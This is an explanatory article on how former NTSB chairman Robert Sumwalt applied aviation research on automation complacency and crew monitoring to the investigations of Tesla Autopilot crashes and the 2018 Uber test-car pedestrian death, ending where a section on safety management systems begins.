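# Robert Sumwalt's aviation lessons on automation complacency applied to self-driving cars

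## Who is Robert Sumwalt, and what did aviation teach him about automation?

Robert L. Sumwalt is an American air-safety specialist who was an airline pilot for 24 years and then served on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. He joined the Board in August 2006, became its chairman in August 2017 and retired in June 2021. Late in his tenure, the Board began investigating crashes of cars, several of them Teslas, that had been steering themselves while the driver attended to something else. Sumwalt judged those crashes using ideas about pilots and autopilots that he had been developing since the 1990s.

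Sumwalt became an airline pilot in 1981 and flew for Piedmont Airlines and US Airways, logging more than 14,000 hours. He also trained and tested other pilots, and he chaired the human factors and training group of the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association. Through most of the 1990s he also worked as a research consultant to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential incident reports from pilots and others in aviation. That job is probably more relevant here than his flight hours, because he began to count the ways crews fail to watch their aircraft while working there. After the airlines he ran the flight department of an energy company, SCANA. He now directs a research centre at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, the Boeing Center for Aviation and Aerospace Safety.

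The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot write safety rules or order recalls. Those powers belong to regulators, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars. NTSB staff draft each major report, and the Board, which has five members when full, decides the findings, probable cause and recommendations at a public meeting. Sumwalt's remarks at these meetings were his own views, while findings carry the authority of the whole Board. In *Opening Statement of Robert L. Sumwalt, III* (2017), he told a Senate committee that investigating an accident is not enough to prevent the next one, and that the agency also has to turn its analysis into recommendations and track what becomes of them. By then, he had helped decide the cause of more than 150 accidents.

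*Automation complacency* is failing to check an automated system closely enough because it usually works. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes an old NASA coding manual that traces complacency to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Overreliance* is trusting automation to do more than it can, or to work outside the conditions its designers had in mind. *Mode confusion* is being wrong about which functions the automation is currently performing. A person can experience all three at once, and they are hard to separate in real accidents.

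For cars, the key distinction is between partial driving automation and an automated driving system. With partial automation (Level 2 on the industry scale), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. A Level 2 driver therefore has much the same job as a pilot with the autopilot on. The NTSB still reasons this way. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, delivered in March 2026, Jennifer Homendy, who succeeded Sumwalt as chair, cited decades of research, including aviation research, to support the view that people are badly suited to monitoring automation.

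### Eastern 401 and the study of watching

In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light. Someone inadvertently bumped the autopilot off, but the crew carried on as though it were still flying the aircraft and missed the descent that followed until the aircraft hit the ground. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, writing for NASA in 1998, used the crash as an example that most pilots would already know. Price (2019), in a set of NTSB slides titled *What Accident Investigation Has Taught Us (And Continues to Teach Us)*, lists altitude and ground-proximity warning equipment as what the agency recommended afterwards.

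In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) offered what they called the first empirical evidence of how such complacency affects performance. Their 40 subjects completed four 30-minute sessions of a desktop flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored a set of gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some subjects and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, subjects with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the varying one. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, however, subjects caught failures very efficiently with either routine.

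The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes an experiment of the same design in more detail. The experiment had 24 subjects and 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The constant routine caught 14 of the 16 for half of its group and 9 for the other half, which left two or seven for the human. The experimenters had told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable. Subjects with the variable routine were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters shut the routine off. The constant group then improved but never matched the variable group.

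Within the constant group, whether the automation was consistently good or consistently mediocre made no significant difference, which doesn't fit the way people usually tell this story. Attention seems to have been dulled by the automation's consistency rather than its quality. The researchers suspected that the problem would persist with automation that was 99 or 100 percent reliable, which is closer to a real cockpit, but they had not tested this. A 1989 experiment with a simulated air traffic control task had not shown such an effect.

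In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* (1997), Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues coded 200 airline incident reports from working pilots. In 64 of them (32 percent), the crew had failed to monitor the automation adequately, and 47 of those reports involved the automation's mode. For instance, a pilot tried to follow an airway while the autopilot was only holding a heading. About 76 percent of the monitoring errors began during climb, descent or approach, or as the aircraft was about to leave cruising altitude. The most common distraction was programming the flight management computer, which appeared in 52 reports.

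Crews caught many of their own errors, but late. Where the reports gave a figure, the aircraft had strayed by 1,100 feet on average, or had flown 11 miles, before anyone noticed. Controllers at that time kept most traffic only 1,000 feet apart vertically. The team had expected onboard alarms to catch most of the errors, but only 23 reports mentioned them.

Sumwalt and colleagues were also surprised that in 40 percent of cases the crew reported at most one other task. This seems to conflict with the laboratory result that people with nothing else to do monitor well. The half-hour laboratory sessions may be too short to show how a long flight affects attention, or pilots may leave tasks out when they report their own lapses. Sumwalt's team warned that such reports reflect the biases of the people who file them, and that their sample could not show how common monitoring errors were in general.

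Sumwalt's fullest statement of his position as a pilot came five years later in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002), which collected figures from several sources. In an NTSB study of 37 accidents caused by airline crews, 84 percent involved inadequate monitoring or a failure to challenge a colleague. Sumwalt was still showing that figure to airline trainers in *Training for Enhancing Flight Crew Monitoring and Cross-checking Skills* (Sumwalt, 2009). It is weaker evidence than it looks, because accidents caused by crews will naturally involve many errors that nobody caught. Better evidence comes from observers who audited more than 2,000 airline flights, most of them presumably uneventful, and found that crews failed to detect 64 percent of their unintentional errors.

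The 2002 paper gives four reasons for poor monitoring. First, airlines had not made it a primary duty; their lists for the pilot who was not flying covered the radio, the landing gear and the flight log. Second, airlines tended to punish monitoring. If a first officer watches a complicated taxi route instead of typing in take-off data, the captain may notice only the delay. Third, continuous scanning is unnatural because people like to finish one task before they turn to another. Fourth, serious errors are so rare that pilots become bored and complacent. Only the fourth reason is complacency in the strict sense, and the first two are more the airline's fault than the pilot's.

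US Airways had begun to act on all this. It renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and made monitoring a primary responsibility of both pilots in its manual. When one pilot programmed the computer, the other had to watch the aircraft. On quiet stretches they could take turns monitoring, provided each told the other when relaxing. Crews were to brief the approach before leaving cruising altitude, because those who did it later made 1.6 times as many errors during the descent. Simulator instructors planted subtle failures, such as an autopilot that did not level off where it should. Students tended to miss the first failure but had usually learned to look for them by the third session.

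Sumwalt and his colleagues disputed the common industry saying that humans are not good monitors. They accepted that this might be true of untrained people, but "firmly" believed that policy and training could change it. At the time this was more a belief than a result, because the airline was still looking for a way to compare performance before and after. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review does not refute the US Airways programme, because planting failures in a simulator is more than simple practice, but it is a reason to expect less from telling people to try harder.

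### The Volpe talk

On 13 April 2012 Sumwalt, now six years into his time on the Board, spoke at a roundtable on automation and the human at the Volpe Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation. The emphasis had moved from the pilot to the machine. Sumwalt (2012), in *What Transportation Accidents Reveal About Automation*, went "back to basics" with six principles from Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who had written on human-centred automation:

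- To command effectively, the operator must be involved.
- To be involved, the operator must be informed.
- The operator must be able to monitor the automation.
- The automation must be predictable.
- The automation must also be able to monitor the operator.
- Each must know what the other intends.

The requirement that the machine monitor the person was easy to overlook in 2012, but it became central when the Board investigated Tesla crashes.

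Next he drew a box to illustrate human-centred automation. The operator controls the vehicle and moves freely inside the box, hardly aware of the system. If the operator strays towards the edge, the automation informs, cautions or warns, and if necessary takes over and brings the vehicle back. Positive Train Control, which he mentioned later in the talk, works roughly this way. The engineer drives, and the system brakes if the train is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast.

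The opposite arrangement takes the operator out of the control loop and leaves them only to monitor. Sumwalt's examples were the Washington subway and Colgan Air Flight 3407. He had chaired the NTSB's hearing on a 2009 collision between two subway trains, after which investigators found faults in the train control system. The Colgan aircraft crashed on approach to Buffalo in February 2009 after its speed fell by 50 knots in 21 seconds, killing 50 people. Between the two examples, he quoted the engineer Thomas Sheridan (spelled "Sheraton" in the slides) on the contradiction in this design. Designers keep a human to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, but it has become evident that people may not do that job well.

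Sumwalt called the worst outcome "primary/backup inversion". The human is supposed to be in charge, with the automation assisting, but the operator comes to rely on the automation entirely and becomes its backup, who may not be paying attention when needed. He said that people are poor monitors of highly automated, highly reliable systems, and that a design should leave "no cats watching TV".

This is blunter than the 2002 paper and goes a little further than the research supports. Subjects in the 1993 study monitored well when they had nothing else to do, and poorly when they had competing tasks and the automation never varied. The slides are also one-sided. Sumwalt put only question marks under the disadvantages of human-centred automation and under the advantages of the alternative. Both lists could be filled in, since an operator who stays in the loop still makes ordinary errors, and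 automation that takes over a task can remove them.

The most useful part of the talk for what came later is probably a list that he took from MIL-STD-882D, a US military standard for system safety. It ranks remedies for a hazard in order of preference:

1. Design the hazard out.
2. If that is impossible, put up guards that reduce people's exposure to it.
3. If neither is possible, warn people.
4. Develop procedures and training.

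Nearly everything in the US Airways programme belongs on the bottom line. This isn't a criticism of the programme, since an airline cannot redesign an Airbus, but a Board member can address the manufacturer. Sumwalt still considered training important. He quoted the researcher David Woods on the myth that more automation reduces the need for human expertise, when it actually creates new things to know. He then cited an accident aboard the cruise ship Crown Princess, where wrong inputs and poor training on an integrated navigation system contributed to the accident.

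### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, fifteen months after the talk, a Boeing 777 struck the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes what is close to a textbook case of mode confusion.

The aircraft was approaching in clear weather but was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. The crew had set the system's altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit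 noticed the change.

At 500 feet the speed had just dropped to the correct 137 knots, and with the engines idling it kept falling. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft was no longer able to.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would keep him from getting too slow. He later told investigators he was "astonished" that it had not, according to AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'* (2014). If both of the cockpit's flight-director switches had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots and saved him from the error. The instructor beside him followed an informal Asiana habit of turning both off and one back on, but the two were never off together.

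The Board found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanaged descent, unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late attempt to climb away. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. At the meeting on 24 June 2014, Sumwalt said, "I don't happen to believe this accident is about crew competency," according to AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014). He thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something Boeing had never designed it to do, because of unclear documents and training that may have misled him. An Asiana ground instructor had described HOLD as an anomaly, but Sumwalt pointed out that it was how the system normally worked. He added that one instructor knew of at least three other cases of confusion over the autothrottle, and that other airlines had told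 him their pilots did not understand HOLD well.

Roger Cox, a senior NTSB investigator, countered that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebodies since the early 1980s. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* (2014) reported that Boeing rejected the finding on complexity and cited more than 55 million safe landings with the system. That record shows that the design seldom leads to a crash, but it is poor evidence that pilots understand the design, because misunderstanding HOLD does no harm until the speed decays and nobody is watching. Sumwalt's evidence, though anecdotal, did concern pilots' understanding.

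The Board called for a simpler autoflight design and a low-speed alert suited to landing, since the existing one was meant for cruise. It also called for better training on the automation and more flying by hand at Asiana, whose policy had been to use all the automation available.

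## How did lessons from aircraft autopilots shape his criticism of Tesla's Autopilot?

In May 2016, less than two years after the Asiana meeting, a man died in Florida in a Tesla that was steering itself. Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, includes Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The Board decided the case on 12 September 2017, a month after Sumwalt became chairman.

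### Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May, Joshua Brown, 40, was driving a Model S on US-27A near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across his path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which sheared off its roof. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) is based mainly on data from the car. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime six times. Brown last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, to set his cruising speed.

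Those 25 seconds are about 1 percent of the time Autopilot was on. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Sumwalt (2019) put the share at 2 percent and at one point dated the crash to March 2016. The investigation report is the better source for the share and the date.

The Board blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and on Brown, who was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to his overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. Nothing had malfunctioned, but Tesla had not designed the car to recognise crossing traffic. NHTSA found no defect and heard of no manufacturer whose automatic braking could handle such traffic.

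The NTSB called steering-wheel force a poor substitute for measuring attention, because driving is mainly a visual task. The weight of a hand is enough to trigger the sensor, wherever the driver is looking. Above 45 mph, drivers could also keep their hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first warning, and a touch restarted the sequence. To support its criticism, the NTSB cited the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, along with other studies of how badly people monitor automation.

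This criticism also means that a driver with no hand on the wheel may still be watching the road. The better evidence that Brown was inattentive is that he did nothing, although the two drivers had at least ten seconds to see each other. Investigators never established why he was inattentive, and one laptop and his phone were too damaged to give a clear answer.

The other problem was where Brown was driving. A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it was built for, like road type, speed and weather. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. Neither road on Brown's route was limited-access, yet Autopilot worked on both. Tesla's software did distinguish between them, holding him to 5 mph over the limit on the undivided road where he started but allowing up to 90 mph on US-27A. Tesla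 therefore had much of the information it needed to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, but used it only to cap Autopilot's speed.

Sumwalt said after the meeting that "system safeguards were lacking," according to Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017). He thought Tesla had given the driver far too much leeway to look away. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had opened the meeting by saying that perfect self-driving cars would prevent tens of thousands of deaths a year, but that until they arrive "somebody still has to drive".

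### The statement Hart wrote and Sumwalt joined

Another Board member, Christopher Hart, made the Williston report's most explicit comparison with aviation in a concurring statement. Sumwalt joined the statement, so he evidently agreed with it, but the arguments and wording are Hart's.

Hart wrote that aviation at first automated things simply because it could. The industry learned from experience that this doesn't necessarily make the human and the machine work better together, and moved towards what he called "human-centric" automation. This is close to the idea Sumwalt had taken from Billings for his 2012 talk. Hart considered the Williston crash an example of what happens when a company introduces automation "because we can" without thinking enough about the human.

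He had several failings in mind. Few owners read the manual, and even a driver who had read it could reasonably have taken US-27A for a highway. Drivers impressed by their car may also test how far they can push it. Another failing was the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know that they still have a crucial job when the autopilot is flying, but "Joe and Suzy Public" may conclude that they don't need to pay attention.

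Hart gave no evidence of what the public understood by the word, and Brown sounds more like Hart's experimenting owner than someone misled by a label. Brown's family said he had "studied and tested that car as a passion" and that the car was not to blame for his death. The Board did find that his use of Autopilot showed a lack of understanding of its limits, but it did not determine in its analysis whether he hadn't known Tesla's guidance or hadn't followed it.

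Hart also asked for a "graceful exit" when automation fails or encounters a situation its designers never considered. He wrote that airliners will keep their pilots for some time because nobody has found such an exit for them. His examples were the 1989 Sioux City accident, in which an engine explosion disabled all the hydraulics, and the 2009 bird strike in New York that disabled both engines. If a Tesla driver remained unresponsive, Autopilot would, as a last resort, stop the car in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. No signs would warn approaching drivers of the stopped car, and the NTSB had investigated many interstate crashes into slow or stationary traffic, most of which occurred after a mile or two of warning signs.

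Hart wondered whether a situation with no graceful exit should be avoided altogether. That seems too strict a test for cars, since a driver who collapses in an ordinary car has no graceful exit either, and stopping in the lane is probably better than continuing at 74 mph. His question works better as an argument for noticing much earlier that the driver has stopped responding.

### What the Board asked for, and the replies

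The Board sent two recommendations to Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. It asked them to build in safeguards that limit the automation to the conditions it was designed for (H-17-41), and to find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged and to alert a driver who isn't (H-17-42). It also asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying that manufacturers had installed the H-17-41 safeguards (H-17-38).

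H-17-41 is a guard and H-17-42 is mostly a better warning in the ranking of remedies that Sumwalt presented in 2012. Both are stronger than the manual Tesla had been relying on.

Five of the six manufacturers told the Board what they were doing about both requests. According to Sumwalt's testimony, Tesla answered that design limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because the driver determines where it is acceptable to use them. Tesla sent no official reply about driver monitoring. Its position fits the definition of Level 2, which leaves the driver responsible, but relies on drivers knowing and respecting the limits, and the Williston crash was evidence that some don't. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in very similar circumstances in Delray Beach, Florida, again on a road with cross traffic.

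Tesla had already updated its software in September 2016. The update cut the wait for the first warning above 45 mph to two minutes, or three when following another car, and locked drivers out of Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. A United Nations rule for Europe, due to take effect in early 2018, required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel.

NHTSA first replied that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would act if it found a defect. Sumwalt told the senators that this "reactive, rather than proactive" position was misguided. In a letter to him that June, NHTSA (2020) explained that operating conditions vary by weather, light, traffic, road type and other factors, and that systems differ widely and can change through software updates. Federal vehicle standards must by law be objective and practicable, and the agency thought it would be extraordinarily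 challenging, "if not impossible", to write one that covered all this variation. It added that it couldn't safely test a system on a closed track if the system worked only on mapped roads.

This is a reasonable argument against a single standard for every condition. It is much weaker against a narrower rule about road type. Such a rule would have addressed the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, and Tesla's software could already identify road type to some extent. NHTSA didn't consider that option in its letter.

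### Mountain View

By the time of that letter, the Board had decided a second major Tesla case. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Model X with Autopilot on along US-101 in Mountain View, California. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car moved left out of its lane into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and Huang died in hospital. An earlier crash had wrecked the cushion in front of the barrier, and the state hadn't repaired it.

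Tesla began as a party to the investigation, as it had been at Williston, a role that lets companies supply technical help. The NTSB removed it in a letter to Elon Musk dated 12 April 2018, objecting that Tesla had released information about the crash before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

The Board found that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of its limitations, and that Huang hadn't responded because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the system. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness". These findings went further than those on the Williston crash, where the car had only failed to detect a hazard that somebody else created.

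At the meeting on 25 February 2020, Sumwalt addressed drivers as well as manufacturers. He said that the owner of a partially automated car does not own a self-driving car, and so can't sleep, read, text or play video games in it (The Outline, *The scariest thing about self-driving cars*, which misdates the crash to May 2018). He also said it was time to stop enabling drivers to "pretend that they have driverless cars" (Beene and Levin, 2020, *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*), and criticised a lack of safeguards against "foreseeable misuses of technology" (The Nation Thailand, 2020, *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*). The point about foreseeable misuse is closest to his aviation work, because it implies that designers should plan for lapses of attention.

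The Board issued further recommendations on partial automation:

- H-20-2 asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, and the ease of misusing it, posed an unreasonable risk.
- H-20-3 asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with the standards body SAE International.
- H-20-4 asked it to make such monitoring compulsory in new Level 2 cars.

NHTSA replied in June 2020 that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, and that it was still researching driver monitoring.

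### Misleading names, overreliance or mode confusion?

Sumwalt's statements about driving mostly don't warn about mode confusion, even though he was a former airline pilot who had sat on the Asiana case. The Asiana pilot believed that the autothrottle was controlling his speed after it had stopped doing so. But nothing in the Tesla findings suggests that Brown or Huang was wrong about whether Autopilot was on.

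Brown may have believed the car would brake for a crossing truck, a mistake that would resemble the Asiana pilot's. But the Tesla had never been able to recognise crossing traffic, so this belief would have been overreliance.

In his 2019 testimony, Sumwalt said that the names of Nissan's ProPilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot could add to public confusion about how automated the cars are. This confusion is about what kind of product someone has bought, and it would exist even if the dashboard displayed the current mode perfectly.

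Sumwalt's criticism was mostly about overreliance and complacency. Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator's 'Misguided' Approach* (2020) quotes him as saying that the Mountain View crash shows how cars with this kind of automation "can lead drivers to be complacent", and that phones can be so addictive that people won't put them down. His vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, described automation complacency as what happens with a system that "almost kind of always works, except when it doesn't".

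Neither explanation fully fits Huang's case. Beene and Levin reported that his car had veered towards the same barrier before, so he had reason to distrust it there. A more modest product name would probably have told him nothing new. The appeal of his phone may explain his inattention better than trust in the car does, although the automation made it possible for him to play on it for so long.

### Tesla's safety defence

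Tesla responded to the Williston findings by saying that Autopilot "significantly increases safety". It cited the January 2017 report in which NHTSA closed its own Williston investigation and said that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla added Autosteer.

The 40 percent figure turned out to be unsupported. Quality Control Systems, a statistics consultancy, sued to obtain the data and reported in 2019 that fewer than 6,000 of about 44,000 cars had complete mileage records. The crash rate among those cars had gone up, but they may not have been typical, so this is poor evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. The Board had already said in 2017 that nobody could determine the safety effect of these systems without reliable figures for the miles driven with them, and had asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report those figures (H-17-40).

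By 2020 Tesla was citing its own research to show that drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it. It now claims that its more capable system, Full Self-Driving, is seven times safer than human drivers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, notes that Tesla is comparing the system with an estimated US average. Such an average includes older cars and different roads, so it can't isolate what the automation contributes. Sumwalt's criticism doesn't depend on whether Tesla's systems are safer overall, because a system could reduce total crashes and still allow some preventable ones through weak monitoring.

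### Where matters stand in late 2026

The United States still has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), published after two crashes involving Fords, the NTSB found an "urgent need" for such a standard, six years after its recommendation H-20-3. The Board also repeated one earlier recommendation to NHTSA and reclassified others.

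The formal status of the older requests is less clear. In 2019 the Board rated NHTSA's answer on H-17-38 unacceptable, and in 2020 NHTSA asked the Board to close the matter. NTSB's undated list, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, marks only one partial-automation recommendation as closed, H-17-43, a request that two trade associations tell their members about design-domain safeguards. The 2026 reclassifications may have changed that.

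Tesla has changed its driver monitoring more than its replies to the Board suggest. In 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive, so NHTSA eventually did much of what the Board had asked for in H-20-2. Tesla now also uses a cabin camera, which can in principle detect signs of inattention that a steering sensor can't.

Videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas suggest that drivers can still defeat or evade the camera monitoring, although the videos can't show how common this is. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a September letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi about 43 such videos, 17 of them from this year. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well the safeguards work when something blocks the camera or when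 drivers wear sunglasses or hats.

Regulators now agree with Hart about the name. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's conclusion that "Autopilot" is misleading and breaks state law, according to its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. It also discontinued Autopilot in the US and Canada, as Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reported, but sued on 13 February 2026 to overturn the false-advertising finding. The word remained on its cars in other countries. In October 2026, after Germany's transport ministry objected to "Full Self-Driving", Tesla renamed that system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. In the US it is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California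 ruling concerned advertising, so it doesn't establish that the name caused any crash.

The end of Autopilot in North America also limits what H-17-41 can achieve. Tesla's manual once confined Autosteer to certain roads, and in H-17-41 the Board wanted the software to enforce that limit. Tesla advertises Full Self-Driving as able to drive "almost anywhere" under supervision. Keeping a system within its stated domain restricts little when that domain is nearly every road, so safety depends much more on driver monitoring.

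## Why did he answer the Uber test-car death with airline-style safety management?

Unlike Tesla, Uber could choose who drove its test cars. It had hired the woman at the wheel of the one that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, trained her, paid her to watch the road and installed a camera facing her. Sumwalt and the Board therefore treated her inattention as a risk that the company should have expected and controlled. Their remedy was a safety management system (SMS), a formal process that airlines already used to find, reduce and track risks across an organisation.

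### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, then still in development. The system did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped, while the operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was doing about 44 mph on North Mill Avenue. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what followed from the car's data:

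| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
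| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked only after the impact.

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history of crossing the road. The software could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

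Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely within Uber's braking limit, which was lower than the car's capability.

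This left the operator with an alarm only 0.2 seconds before the collision. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging, so even an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking, so the results may overstate how well the braking would have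 worked. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo XC90 either missed it or slowed significantly.

### The operator and her employer

The operator's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had put the phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and she looked down there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before the crash and lasted about five seconds.

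She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events, but its data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her.

The NTSB found that the operator's long distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg, in an individual statement, attributed her distraction to those successful trips. But streaming television at work is also ordinary rule-breaking, and the NTSB described her longest glance, of 26.5 seconds, as deliberate. Evidence that she looked away more as the trips accumulated would be stronger, but the NTSB gives no figures on this.

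The distinction matters less for judging Uber, because a second person in the car could have interrupted either kind of inattention, and Uber had removed that person about five months before the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while another noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test vehicles. The Board found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

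Uber also had reason to know that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed videos from the cars and identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. It fired nine and retrained nine, although its disciplinary rules called for dismissal. Uber said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, so 18 is probably an undercount. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

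### Sumwalt's diagnosis and the Board's

Sumwalt opened the Board meeting on 19 November 2019 by calling the failures of both the automated system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem: an ineffective safety culture", according to NDTV (2019). *Safety culture* means the shared values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation manages safety. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him describing the culture "that existed at the time", wording that allows for the changes Uber had made since. He also wanted every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to study the crash, according to CBS News' *NTSB* (2019).

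The Board's formal conclusion gives the operator more prominence. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
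- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

A draft of the Senate testimony Sumwalt was to give the next day has almost the same text, but refers to oversight of "the vehicle operator" and to "the operator's" complacency, where the adopted version uses the plural. The change may be only editorial, but the plural fits Sumwalt's diagnosis better because it makes complacency a problem for the whole test programme.

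### What an SMS would have required

The Federal Aviation Administration promotes a four-part safety management system (SMS), which other transport industries have adopted. The NTSB found Uber deficient in all four parts.

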